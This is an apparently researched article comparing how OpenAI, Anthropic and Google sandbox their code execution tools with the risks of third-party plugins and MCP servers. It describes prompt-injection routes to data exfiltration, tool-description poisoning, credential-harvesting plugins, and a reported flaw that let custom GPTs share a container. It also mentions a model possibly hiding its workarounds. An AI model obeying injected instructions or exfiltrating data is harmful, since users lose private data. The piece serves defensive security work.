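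A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and has its own kernel. That kernel handles the Python program's requests, and the host receives only a low-level request to read a block from a virtual disk. If the program takes over the kernel, it controls only its own virtual machine. To get further, it must exploit a flaw in the virtualization layer, which offers much less to attack than a full Linux kernel. The main drawback is memory use, because every virtual machine carries its own operating system. The Code, a newsletter for programmers, calls small virtual machines the gold standard for keeping customers apart. For running untrusted code from many users, it recommends either small virtual machines or gVisor, and warns against relying on ordinary containers alone.

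WebAssembly is a compact program format that web browsers can run. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can't make system calls directly. It can call only the functions that the surrounding software supplies, so it can read `customers.csv` only if that software provides the file. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* identifies Canvas, ChatGPT's editor, as a WebAssembly sandbox that runs in the browser. Code in Canvas therefore runs on the user's computer, and an escape from the sandbox would endanger that computer rather than OpenAI's servers.

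### Which methods the providers use

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually specific description of a sandbox used at OpenAI. The researchers tested Codex, an early model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. At 200 attempts per problem, a full test required running 32,800 programs that nobody had read. The sandbox was meant to stop these programs from altering the host, leaving anything behind on it, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out.

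They judged that a malicious program in an ordinary container could compromise the host, so they chose gVisor as the main protection. They also protected the surrounding machines by blocking every network connection except those that controlled the experiment. They did this with eBPF, a way of running small filtering programs inside the Linux kernel.

This was a research system, so it doesn't establish how ChatGPT works five years later, but more recent evidence suggests that ChatGPT also uses gVisor. The gVisor project lists OpenAI as a user for "some higher-risk tasks", such as code execution. When the blogger pncnmnp had ChatGPT print its container's start-up log in 2026, the first line read "Starting gVisor...". Park had earlier found Docker containers under Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers, which is compatible with these findings because gVisor can run underneath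 both.

In the guide to its developer tool, Code Interpreter, OpenAI calls each container "a fully sandboxed virtual machine" but doesn't name the virtualization software. The tool may use a different design from ChatGPT, or OpenAI may be using "virtual machine" loosely.

Anthropic has disclosed more about the sandboxes in its apps than about the one in its API. Willison has often complained that sandbox products lack thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, and he praised Anthropic's overview of its sandboxes as an exception. According to that overview, the Claude.ai website uses gVisor, while Cowork runs a full virtual machine on the user's computer. In its guide to the API tool, Anthropic promises full isolation from the host and other containers but doesn't name a method. It may well use gVisor there too.

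Google discloses the least. *코드 실행*, the Korean edition of Google Cloud's guide, describes the environment as fixed and isolated but does not explain how Google isolates it.

A customer who knows which isolation method the provider uses still can't tell whether the provider has configured it well or keeps it up to date. The method also affects only one of the risks. A program inside the best virtual machine can still send out a customer list if it has open network access.

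### Separation between customers and between users

Anthropic states that no two users of the Claude apps share a sandbox. In its API, each request gets a new container unless the developer sends the ID of an earlier one. Code can read only the container's working directory. Each container belongs to a workspace, which is a subdivision of the developer's account. OpenAI runs commands in its hosted shell without administrator rights, so a program can do less even inside its own container.

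These rules separate one developer from another, but each developer has to separate its own users. Suppose a tutoring company sends all its pupils' requests to one container to avoid uploading the same textbook repeatedly. Anthropic or OpenAI treats the company as a single customer, so the provider's isolation does not stop a program that the model writes for one pupil from opening an essay that another pupil uploaded earlier.

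OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to use separate environments for users who must not share data, which means at least one container per user. A developer serving a class must then upload the same textbook to each pupil's container, but this is worth doing to keep the pupils' work separate.

### Memory, processors and time

Resource limits stop one customer's program from slowing down everyone else's. They also reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, such as an endless loop that would otherwise occupy a processor until someone noticed.

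The table gives the current documented limits for developers. "OpenAI containers" are the containers used by Code Interpreter and OpenAI's hosted shell, which lets models run terminal commands. The Agents API is a newer OpenAI service for longer tasks and is in beta.

| Limit | Anthropic API | OpenAI containers | OpenAI Agents API | Gemini API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 5 GiB | 1, 4, 16 or 64 GB | 1, 4 or 16 GB | Not listed |
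| Disk | 5 GiB | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Processors | 1 | Not listed | 1, 2 or 4 (virtual) | Not listed |
| Internet | None | Off by default | On by default | Not listed |
| Running time | Capped, but the general figure is not listed | Not listed | Not listed | 30 seconds |
| Input files | Various types, through the Files API | Various types, including office files and archives | Files API or inline | Must fit the model's context window |
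| Adding libraries | No | Possible if the developer opens the network | Yes | No |
| Container expiry | 30 days after creation | 20 minutes without use | May follow an hour without activity or keep-alive signals | Not listed |

Memory limits how large a data set a program can handle. A table of 100 million numbers, at 8 bytes each, takes 800 MB. That just fits in OpenAI's default 1 GB, but many operations copy the data, which would make the program run out of memory. A developer can avoid this by choosing the 4 GB size. Anthropic's 5 GiB is also enough for this table, but developers can't buy more memory for much larger ones.

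Such a table would exceed Gemini's file limit long before it filled the available memory. Google bases the maximum input file size on the number of tokens the model can read at once. For a model that can read a million tokens, at an average of four characters per token, the largest text file is about 4 MB. The limit is lower for a file of numbers, because numbers usually take more tokens per character. The environment includes about 40 libraries, among them pandas and TensorFlow, so the restriction affects the amount of data more than the kinds of analysis.

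Gemini's code can run for up to 30 seconds, which is ample time to sum prime numbers but far too little to train most machine learning models. If the code produces an error, Gemini may rewrite and rerun it up to five times. Anthropic limits how long every tool call can run but gives a figure only for programmatic tool calling, where each block of Python can run for 90 seconds. In the newest version of the tool, Claude is given the 90-second limit so that it can divide long work into shorter blocks.

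The resources a program can see may also differ from those it can use. pncnmnp's ChatGPT container appeared to have 4 GB of memory and 56 processor cores, but someone who seemed to be a former OpenAI employee had explained online that containers share the cores. A program that started 56 parallel jobs might therefore run much more slowly than it would with 56 cores to itself.

None of these limits does much to prevent data theft. Sending a customer list to another server takes less than a second and almost no memory, so the network setting matters far more.

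### Network policy as two lists

Anthropic's API sandbox has no internet access, and developers cannot change that. OpenAI's hosted containers also start without network access, but *Shell*, OpenAI's guide to the hosted shell, explains how developers can enable it with two allowlists. An administrator first lists the domains that the organization permits, and the developer then lists in each request the domains that the task needs. A container can contact only domains that appear on both lists.

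In OpenAI's example, the model has to install two Python packages, fetch pages about software releases and write a digest of them. The request lists three domains:

- `pypi.org`, the main catalog of Python packages.
- `files.pythonhosted.org`, which stores the package files.
- `github.com`, a site where programmers publish code.

If the administrator has listed these three domains and the company's own website, the request passes, but the container can't reach the company's website because the request didn't list it. OpenAI rejects the whole request if the administrator hasn't listed `github.com`, rather than dropping that domain and allowing the others. If the developer leaves out the network policy, the container stays offline whatever the administrator has listed.

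Rejecting the request is a good choice because it exposes the mismatch immediately. A container that started with only some of its domains might fail halfway through the task, and the model might work around the missing pages without making that clear.

OpenAI enforces the policy outside the container. According to *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), all outbound traffic passes through a proxy, a separate program that checks each request against the allowlist and keeps the traffic observable. An injected instruction may lead the model to try to contact an attacker's server, but it doesn't change the proxy's allowlist.

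OpenAI's Agents API has the opposite default, allowing outbound access unless the developer disables it, restricts it or uses a saved template with a narrower policy. OpenAI's *Containers* lists only two network modes for ordinary containers, disabled and allowlist. A developer who moves a working application from Code Interpreter to the Agents API could therefore give its programs open internet access without configuring the network. Longer tasks often need the internet, which may explain the default, but developers handling private data should set the mode explicitly.

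In its restricted mode, the Agents API accepts between 1 and 100 exact host names. Listing `example.com` doesn't admit `api.example.com`, and if a listed site redirects the program to another host, that host needs its own entry. This makes lists tedious to write, but it also prevents a developer from admitting hundreds of unfamiliar servers with one wildcard.

### Listed sites that accept uploads

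An allowlist controls which sites a program can contact, but usually not whose account on the site receives the data. For example, anyone can open a GitHub account and store files in it. If an injected instruction caused a program to put the sales manager's customer list in an attacker's account, the program would contact only `github.com`. A proxy that checks domain names would let the traffic through because that domain is on the allowlist.

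OpenAI therefore tells developers to list only domains that attackers can't use to receive data. The advice is sound, but few popular sites would qualify. OpenAI's own example list includes `github.com`, as does the list of domains Anthropic approves for its apps. OpenAI also urges caution about intermediaries that forward traffic to other services, since approving one may give access to many unapproved sites.

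Incoming data is also a risk. A package catalog contains code written by thousands of strangers, and Anthropic warns that an attacker could trick Claude into downloading and running untrusted code. A web page can also contain new injected instructions.

An empty allowlist is the safest, and it is enough for many tasks. For other tasks, a company can list a server that it runs itself and that accepts no uploads from outsiders. OpenAI also recommends logging the destinations that programs contact and reviewing the logs periodically. Logs don't prevent leaks, but they let a company find out what data left and when.

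### Placeholder credentials

Some approved sites require a password or an API key, a long secret string that identifies the customer. If the key is in the sandbox for the program to use, a hostile program can read it too. Storing the key as an environment variable, a named setting outside the program's code, doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI warns that generated code can read those values.

OpenAI's alternative is a placeholder. Its example uses the site `httpbin.org` and the harmless key `debug-secret-123`, and works as follows:

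1. The developer includes the key in the request, gives it the name `API_KEY`, and ties it to `httpbin.org`.
2. The model and the container receive only the placeholder `$API_KEY`.
3. The model writes a command that sends the placeholder to the site.
4. Outside the container, OpenAI's proxy checks the destination. If it is `httpbin.org`, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.

If the program sends the placeholder to any other site, that site receives only a meaningless name. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic's overview argues more generally that credentials can't leak from the sandbox if they never enter it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that has found a "creative" path.

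That argument covers copying the key out of the sandbox but not misusing it. If a key allows its holder to delete a company's records, a hostile program can send a deletion command with the placeholder, and the proxy will supply the key. Developers should therefore give each key only the permissions the task needs. A read-only key, for example, limits the damage even if all other protections fail.

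OpenAI's example also shows a smaller gap. It contacts a test page on `httpbin.org` that repeats back the headers it receives, which would include the real key. The proxy may remove keys from replies too, since OpenAI states that raw keys don't appear in text visible to the model, but the guide describes the substitution only for outgoing requests. Most business services don't repeat keys back, so this matters mainly to developers who choose an unusual site.

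### Package downloads in the consumer apps

The apps often have more network access than the APIs. Anthropic's API sandbox can use only the libraries already installed. In the Claude apps, network access is on by default for individual plans, so Claude can download packages from approved sources. These include the main package catalogs for Python, JavaScript and Rust, as well as GitHub and the servers of Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

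Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can choose among four settings:

- No network access.
- Package sources only.
- Package sources and domains that the owner adds.
- All domains except those that Anthropic blocks for legal reasons.

Anthropic recommends that cautious organizations start with no network access and add domains as needed. It says that turning off the network removes "entirely" the risk of data leaving the sandbox, but notes on the same page that MCP connections can communicate regardless of the network setting. An owner who wants that guarantee therefore has to review both the network setting and the MCP connections.

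ChatGPT is harder to describe because its behavior has changed without clear documentation. In January, Willison (2026) reported in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* that programs couldn't make ordinary web requests but could install Python and JavaScript packages through OpenAI's internal proxies. This is a sensible compromise because programs get packages from a server that OpenAI controls, where an attacker has no obvious account for collecting stolen data.

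A summary by news.baeke.info (2026) of Willison's *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, published on August 30, 2026, reports that ordinary ChatGPT chats again blocked package installation, apparently because the feature had regressed. ChatGPT Work, available to people paying at least $20 a month, had real internet access and could install packages and copy code from GitHub. The same subscriber could therefore have an offline sandbox in ordinary chats and an online one in ChatGPT Work. These are one outside user's observations, and OpenAI may have changed the settings since.

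A company that has tested a provider's API therefore can't assume that the apps its employees use have the same limits. If the network setting matters, the company has to check it in those apps.

### What remains after the program ends

Providers also limit how long they keep a container's contents. An OpenAI container, for example, expires 20 minutes after the application's last call. OpenAI then permanently deletes its data and keeps only a description of the container. The developer can also delete the container as soon as the work is done.

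Anthropic saves the state of an idle container after about five minutes, and the developer can restore it until 30 days after the container was created. Anthropic also keeps the container's data for up to 30 days. A developer can therefore resume a project a week later with its files in place, but a payroll file that the application needed for only ten minutes may also stay in storage for a month.

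The difference between the two companies is smaller than it looks from these figures, because data can also remain outside the container. By default, OpenAI stores data from responses for at least 30 days and keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days. If the program printed the salaries, they may still be in those records long after the container is deleted. Both companies also have a separate file service. Even after the container is deleted, this service normally keeps uploaded files until the developer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the developer set.

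The companies differ more clearly on zero data retention agreements. OpenAI's Code Interpreter runs through the Responses API, which is eligible for such an agreement, so approved customers can use the tool without OpenAI storing the responses afterward. The container still holds temporary data while it is active. Anthropic's agreements don't cover its tool, and Anthropic doesn't promise to block the tool for customers who have an agreement, so those customers' developers have to remember the exclusion themselves. Anthropic does reject any request that includes the tool from organizations under its health privacy arrangement.

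Data retention can depend as much on the product as on the company. OpenAI's Agents API isn't eligible for zero data retention, and OpenAI keeps the API's stored data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models normally require 30 days of retention whether or not they run code, so the code execution tool's exclusion from zero data retention changes little for customers using those models.

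Both providers make exceptions for safety. Anthropic may keep conversations that its automated systems flag for up to two years, even under a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI may keep flagged content from particular customers if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. If a program has already sent data to an outside service, deleting the container doesn't delete that copy, which is subject to the service's retention policy.

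## How first-party tools differ from third-party plugins

A third-party plugin's code normally runs on another company's computers, so data leaves the provider's systems every time the model uses the plugin. That company also writes the description the model uses to learn what the plugin does. These two facts explain most of the differences in trust, though not all of them favor the provider's own tool.

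### A flight search in 2023

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduces simplified versions of the two files behind a ChatGPT plugin from Kayak, a travel search company. One file, the manifest, contained the plugin's name, separate descriptions for users and for the model, and a link to the other file, an API specification. The specification listed the operations Kayak's server offered and the inputs for each. One operation was a flight search, whose inputs included the place of departure. According to a note, the search would use an approximate location if the model didn't supply one.

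Suppose a user installed the Kayak plugin and asked for flights to Lisbon in May. ChatGPT had already put Kayak's description and list of operations into the model's context. The model matched the request to the description, chose the flight search and filled in the inputs, which could include details that weren't in the user's prompt, such as the user's country and state. ChatGPT sent the inputs to Kayak's server, which ran Kayak's own software and returned a list of flights. That list entered the context as text, and the model used it to write its reply.

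A plugin developer supplied text to the model both before and after the request, and either text could contain an injected instruction. The manifest also had separate descriptions for users and the model, and ChatGPT did not require them to match, so a developer could tell users one thing and the model another. Kayak's two descriptions were practically identical. OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list had a harmless difference. Users saw "Manages your TODOs!" and the model saw "An app for managing a user's TODOs".

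Like a third-party plugin, a first-party code execution tool has a description in the model's context, and its output enters that context. But the provider writes the tool's description, and the model writes the code it runs. Users can often read this code, so they can check how it produced a result more easily than they can with a plugin. For example, they could see that a program sorted flights by price, but if a travel plugin put its business partners' flights first, they would see only the resulting list.

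### The same exchange through MCP

An MCP server supplies its own list of tools when other software asks for it. In OpenAI's developer guide to MCP, a call goes as follows:

1. The developer puts the server's address in the request's list of tools. An optional setting limits the model to particular tools on that server.
2. OpenAI asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs, which OpenAI adds to the model's context.
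3. The model writes a call, such as a search for "What is the quarterly plan?"
4. By default, OpenAI pauses and asks the developer's application to approve the call.
5. After approval, OpenAI sends the call to the server, which runs its own code and replies.
6. The reply enters the context. OpenAI's response to the developer records what the model sent and what the server returned.

The search query comes from an example in OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations*, in which the server replies with a document's ID, title and web address. Older accounts of MCP also include an opening handshake, in which the two sides agree on the features they support. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 version removed the handshake, and each request now carries that information.

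OpenAI doesn't fetch the list of tools again while it is still in the conversation's context, so a rewritten description won't reach the model mid-conversation. But the developer can change what a tool does on the server at any time without changing its description.

Using MCP doesn't by itself make a tool third-party. OpenAI's introductory example connects to a server that OpenAI runs for its own documentation, and a company can run a server for its own staff.

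### Eight properties compared

The table compares typical cases, and the exceptions are often important.

| Property | First-party code execution tool | Third-party plugin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author of the description | The provider | The outside developer |
| Author of the code | The model, for each task | The outside developer, in advance |
| Where the code runs | The provider's sandbox | Usually the developer's servers |
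| Who receives the data | The provider, and any site the sandbox contacts | The provider and the developer |
| Who vets it | The provider, with some outside audits | Varies, and may fall to the customer |
| Approval for each call | Usually none | Often required, but customers can relax it |
| Outside effects | None if the network is closed | Whatever the service offers |
| Who can repair it | The provider | The developer, though the provider can block it |

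### Who receives the data

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026), published for business customers, describes ordinary ChatGPT apps and custom MCP apps separately. A custom MCP app connects ChatGPT to a server that the customer or another company runs. OpenAI states that data sent to such a server leaves its trust boundary, and that customers must treat this as sharing the data externally. If a European company has set ChatGPT to keep its data in Europe, that setting does not bind the server's operator.

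OpenAI states that data accessed through ordinary apps, such as the one for Google Drive, stays inside the boundary. This makes sense for a file that ChatGPT retrieves, but the search query still has to reach Google. The query usually reveals little, since Google already stores the file. It reveals more if the model includes material from elsewhere in it, such as the name of a company that the user secretly plans to buy.

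OpenAI says an app receives only what is in each request and gets no general access to a user's saved memories. But the app's developer decides what the request should contain. OpenAI gives the example of a flight-booking server whose schedule lookup has input fields for a summary of the conversation and the user's annual income and home address. None of these is needed to find a departure time, but a model that fills in every field will send all of them. OpenAI advises customers to check a server's input fields when they install it.

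When a first-party tool runs code on the provider's servers without network access, it doesn't share the user's data with anyone new, because the provider already has the conversation and the uploaded files. This is the strongest argument for preferring a first-party tool over a third-party plugin, but it applies only while the code has no network access.

Who operates a tool matters much less for prompt injection. OpenAI lists six risks that involve injected instructions or excessive data requests, and for each it considers whether trusting the server's developer would make the customer safe. Trust largely removes only one of them, the risk that a malicious server will record private data sent to it in a lookup. An honest company's customer-support server can still return a complaint in which a stranger has hidden instructions, and a first-party tool can open a spreadsheet that contains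 the same kind of instructions.

### Vetting and approval

OpenAI does not vet or certify custom MCP apps. In a business workspace, only an owner or administrator can add one, and each user must then link an account before using it. OpenAI screens text from the apps' servers, blocks known malicious domains and monitors calls. Even so, it tells organizations not to connect to a server unless they know and fully trust the application behind it.

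OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* advises outside developers to request only the permissions they need, publish a data retention policy and check every input. OpenAI can enforce some rules on a plugin's visual interface, which runs inside ChatGPT in a sandbox that OpenAI controls. But it doesn't restrict network access for the server behind that interface, so the server can contact any destination its host allows.

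An administrator's approval can also become outdated. For custom MCP apps, OpenAI lists administrator approval of new or modified tools as a safeguard. For apps in general, when an administrator permits both reading and writing, OpenAI preselects a setting that enables any actions the developer adds later. Unless they change that setting, an administrator who approves a calendar app for viewing and creating events could also be approving a delete function added later.

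The November edition of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification directs applications to obtain explicit consent before they invoke any tool. The July edition (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but leaves interface design to each application. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) identifies three mechanisms that developers use: prompts that block a call until someone approves it, lists of allowed tools, and logs. Only the prompt lets a person stop a particular call. A log can help someone discover a bad call afterward.

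By default, OpenAI's API requires approval before it shares any data with an MCP server, and each approval covers one call. A developer can turn off this requirement for some or all of a server's tools. OpenAI does so in its own introductory example, where the model only searches public documentation. The approval request goes to the developer's application, so the person using it may never see the request.

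For ChatGPT, the whitepaper is harder to interpret. In one passage, OpenAI states that write operations through custom MCP apps are "designed to always require explicit user confirmation". In another, it lists the choices available to administrators for connected apps:

- Confirmation before every read and write.
- Confirmation before writes only.
- Confirmation only before important or potentially sensitive actions.
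- Broader use of apps, subject to OpenAI's safety and policy protections.

OpenAI may always require confirmation for writes through custom MCP apps, whatever the administrator chooses for other apps. The whitepaper is unclear on this, so an administrator who relies on confirmation should test it with a harmless write.

Confirmation also depends partly on developers labeling actions honestly. OpenAI warns that a write can occur even if the server has marked the action as read-only. A malicious developer could therefore label an action that deletes records as a lookup, and a customer who requires confirmation only for writes might not be asked to confirm it.

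Users can tire of these prompts, as they did with Claude Code's. But there is more reason to ask before a plugin acts than before hosted code runs, because a plugin can send an email, which can't be undone.

### OpenAI's 2023 division of labor

OpenAI originally limited its code interpreter and third-party plugins in different ways. The code interpreter could run almost any Python program but had no internet access. A plugin could contact an outside service, but the model could request only the operations the plugin's developer had declared. For example, Kayak's plugin let the model search for flights but not access the rest of Kayak's systems.

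OpenAI called the offline sandbox "the right initial tradeoff" and described third-party plugins as "a safety-first method" of connecting models to the outside world. It also limited its own web browser to retrieving pages, not submitting forms, and noted that this reduced certain risks without eliminating them.

The reasoning works well for each tool separately but less well when a conversation has both. Suppose a program reads a payroll file and prints the salaries. The sandbox has no network access, so the program can't send them anywhere. But the printed salaries are in the model's context, and an injected instruction could lead the model to copy them into a plugin call. The sandbox's network rules don't apply to that call because it doesn't come from the sandbox.

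In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers also argue that risk is a property of the whole session, because users routinely mix tools from several servers. They consider unrestrained shell access dangerous whether it comes through MCP or from the provider.

OpenAI now advises developers to restore the separation themselves. If a task compares a company's public announcement with private customer records, the developer can split it into two requests. In the first, the model collects the public facts with only web search enabled. In the second, it gets those facts and access to the customer records, but no web search. An instruction hidden in a web page can still affect the facts the model collects, but the model has no customer records to leak while it reads the page.

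Providers have also relaxed the other half of the 2023 design, the offline sandbox. OpenAI now lets customers allow its hosted containers to connect to approved sites. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, cloud tasks in Codex, its coding agent, begin with setup scripts that have full internet access, and the agent then runs with access off by default. The scripts can download the packages a project needs before the agent starts reading files that might contain injected instructions.

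When a first-party tool has network access, a program running in it can do more on an approved site than a typical plugin can. The program can send any request the site accepts, while the plugin offers a fixed set of operations with named inputs. Those inputs allow finer control than a domain allowlist. In ChatGPT Enterprise, an administrator can set parameter constraints, which limit the values the model may enter in a particular field. OpenAI's examples restrict emails to recipients at approved domains and GitHub lookups to the organization's own repositories.

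OpenAI's preference for narrow plugins has held up better than its offline sandbox. For sending a report to a colleague, a plugin that can email only company addresses may well be safer than a first-party program with open internet access, even though another company operates the plugin.

### What researchers found in the 2023 plugin store

Iqbal and colleagues listed ways that plugins, users and ChatGPT might attack one another, then looked for plugins that could carry out those attacks. They read by hand the manifests and specifications of 268 plugins that were in OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023, and of a few later ones. If a plugin looked risky, they installed it and tried the relevant feature. They revised their list of attacks throughout the work, which they finished at the end of July.

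They found several kinds of risky plugin:

- Two plugins for managing servers asked for access to users' machines. One of them asked for passwords or private keys directly in the chat.
- Two plugins had duplicates in the store with the same names and files but different hosts, so a user could install the wrong one.
- Two plugins that exported or summarized conversations sent the text to their developers. In one test, the text included login credentials, although that plugin's privacy policy said it collected no personal information.
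- One plugin's description contained commands that changed how ChatGPT wrote to the user, even when the user's request had nothing to do with the plugin.

The researchers call these findings risks because they could not establish malicious intent. For example, a plugin that turns a conversation into a PDF has to receive the conversation, and a duplicate may be a mistake. The examples also can't show how common such plugins were among the 268. But all of them were in the official store, so the study is good evidence that OpenAI's review let risky designs through.

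OpenAI thanked the researchers but replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers responded that the issues put users, plugins, and ChatGPT at risk. Part of the dispute seems to be about whom the review was supposed to protect. A plugin that collects passwords may seriously harm the people who type them without affecting OpenAI's servers.

The plugin store closed in 2024, but the problem with descriptions remains, because MCP tool descriptions enter the model's context in much the same way.

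### Measurements of MCP servers

The broadest recent measurement is *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the official MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and scanned it for patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness. Because such scans produce many false alarms, Kraishan also checked 42 flagged cases by hand for each kind the scanner found and reduced the totals accordingly.

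The scanner flagged 9.57 percent of servers for settings that could let outsiders connect without logging in. Of the 42 cases Kraishan checked, 30 were real, or about 71 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a corrected estimate of 6.83 percent.

| Weakness | Servers flagged (%) | Checked flags that were real (%) | Corrected estimate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open to connections without a login | 9.57 | 71 | 6.83 |
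| Software components with no fixed version | 2.96 | 93 | 2.75 |
| Commands built from unchecked input | 1.06 | 17 | 0.18 |
| User's credential passed to another service | 0.68 | 79 | 0.54 |
| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | 0 | None to check | Not calculated |

Kraishan rates all of these as high-severity except the components with no fixed version. Few servers have more than one weakness, so adding the corrected high-severity figures gives roughly the share of servers with at least one high-severity weakness, about 7.6 percent. One person did all the checking. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for problems the scanner missed, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

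The finding about changes is more worrying for anyone who relies on a single review of a server. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6 percent had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Many were probably harmless edits to descriptions. But 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name, and MCP doesn't notify people who have already installed them. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, though the registry gives users no way to tell a routine move from a takeover. It also keeps no history of the tool definitions that the model reads.

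In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested running servers instead of source code. Across four rounds in July, Padilla found 640 MCP servers on the public internet, tested 414 and identified 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Of the tested servers, 380 (91.8 percent) lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to grant limited access to an account.

That percentage exaggerates how open MCP servers are. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or another credential. In the one round where Padilla counted servers that exposed tools without any credential, 106 of 464 did, or 23 percent. Padilla also excluded servers that refused the initial connection because the tester hadn't logged in, which removed some of the best-protected servers from the sample.

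Kraishan found no cases of tool poisoning, the practice of putting malicious instructions in a tool's name or description, while Padilla flagged 47 servers. These results may not conflict, because Padilla's category is wider and includes servers that change their tools during a session without notice. Kraishan's scanner checked only for recognizable wording in source code, so it would miss disguised instructions. The census is good evidence that crude poisoning is rare in the official registry, but it can't rule out subtler attempts.

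Padilla also found that 193 of the 464 servers confirmed on July 21 had disappeared three days later. Some may have been short-lived experiments. A company that wants to build a service on an outside server needs to know that the operator will still be there to fix it.

Published records contain far fewer problems than these scans suggest. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 entries from CVE, the public catalog of software flaws, and confirmed 24 as MCP vulnerabilities, most of them critical or high in severity. The dataset covers entries up to February. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) also drew on GitHub reports and collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Both counts are small compared with a registry of more than 21,000 servers, probably because few people have examined most of those servers.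 The median server has one star on GitHub.

The averages come from thousands of little-used projects, so they are also weak evidence about a well-known service such as the payment company Stripe, which runs its own server for Stripe accounts. OpenAI recommends servers like this, run by the company whose service they connect to. Popularity alone is a poor guide, however, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and the number of problems in its code.

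### The case against ranking first-party tools higher

Nobody has published a comparable census of first-party sandboxes, and outsiders couldn't easily conduct one. Kraishan could read the code of thousands of MCP servers because their developers had published it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published the full code and configuration of their hosted sandboxes, so MCP servers may look less safe partly because researchers can search their code for flaws.

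Much of the evidence for first-party tools comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic says it has tested code execution in the Claude apps with simulated attacks, but its help page does not include the results. Anthropic encourages organizations to judge the protections against their own security requirements, which is difficult without those results.

Providers allow some outside scrutiny. OpenAI cites an independently audited security program, including a SOC 2 Type II report. For this type of report, an outside auditor checks over a period of months whether a company's security controls work as described. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, a guide for US government customers, lists a similar report, an overview of the security architecture and a summary of penetration tests, all available on request. These materials are better evidence than a provider's assurances, but a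 SOC 2 audit covers a company's general controls and may not include a serious attempt to break out of the sandbox. A customer with sensitive data should ask for the penetration-test summary and check whether it covers the code execution tool.

First-party tools also concentrate risk. A flaw in ChatGPT's sandbox may affect everyone whose data ChatGPT analyzes, whereas a flaw in one MCP server puts that server's users at risk. Attackers therefore have a greater incentive to find flaws in the sandbox. Third-party plugins share some risk too, because many developers build on the same software kits. The 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities include flaws in those kits as well as in individual servers.

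The provider of a hosted tool can repair it for every user. When OpenAI fixes its sandbox, customers don't have to install anything, and most will never know that they were exposed. OpenAI can switch off a third-party plugin, remove it from the directory and notify administrators, but it can't correct code on another company's server. If the flaw is in a shared software kit, each developer has to update separately, and some will have abandoned their projects. Kraishan found 2,548 registry entries that pointed to code repositories that no longer existed.

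I expect quick, universal repair to outweigh the danger of a shared flaw for most users, because someone with a spreadsheet to analyze can't easily track security updates from a dozen plugin developers. But this advantage depends on the provider accepting that there is something to fix. When Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to plugin companies, they learned that at least one had already raised its problem with OpenAI, which had not fixed it even though no one else could.

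## Tools that mix first-party and third-party parts

A tool can belong partly to the provider and partly to someone else. For example, a third party may write the instructions that direct OpenAI's interpreter, or Anthropic may write a program that runs commands on a customer's laptop. When assessing such a tool, it helps to ask who operates the environment, who supplied the instructions or code, and where the data can go.

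### Custom GPTs and the shared container

The builder of a custom GPT writes its instructions and can add reference files, tools such as Code Interpreter, and a connection to an outside service. Suppose a stranger publishes a budgeting GPT with Code Interpreter turned on, and a user uploads a bank statement to it. OpenAI's servers run the Python code, but the stranger's instructions shape what it does.

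According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, builders can't view the conversations that people have with their GPTs. If a user shares a bank statement with a GPT built by a stranger, the stranger therefore gets it only when the GPT has some other way to send it, such as an action that passes part of the conversation to the stranger's server. OpenAI doesn't audit what such services do with the data.

In *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (2024) reported that all the GPTs a person used shared one container with ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI gave each user a separate container, which kept different users' files apart, but it didn't isolate a user's files from the GPTs that user opened. If someone analyzed a bank statement in ChatGPT and then opened a stranger's GPT, that GPT could read the statement. It could also overwrite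 the file, so that a later analysis in ChatGPT would use false numbers.

The shared container also exposed builders' files. When a GPT ran Code Interpreter, ChatGPT copied the GPT's reference files into the container, where the user's other GPTs could read them. The container reset after some idle time, but users couldn't tell when, and a command that Rehberger had used to force a reset no longer worked.

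Rehberger advised users to keep sensitive files out of Code Interpreter, delete uploads when they finished, and be careful with other people's GPTs. He advised builders with private reference files to turn Code Interpreter off. He also recommended that OpenAI run each GPT session in a separate container and automatically check for GPTs with hidden or malicious instructions.

OpenAI received the report in early November 2023 and confirmed that the flaw was a security problem, but didn't answer later questions about progress. Rehberger published his findings after more than 90 days. By then OpenAI had made one apparent change, leaving Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs. It fixed the flaw in May 2024, about six months after the report, and users didn't have to install anything.

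Separate containers don't isolate the text of a conversation. On the web, a user can now type @ to bring a GPT into an existing ChatGPT conversation, which keeps its context. If that conversation already contains figures from the bank statement, the model following the stranger's instructions has those figures in its context, whichever container holds the file. This isn't the same flaw, because the user chose to bring in the GPT, but many users probably don't realize how much they are sharing.

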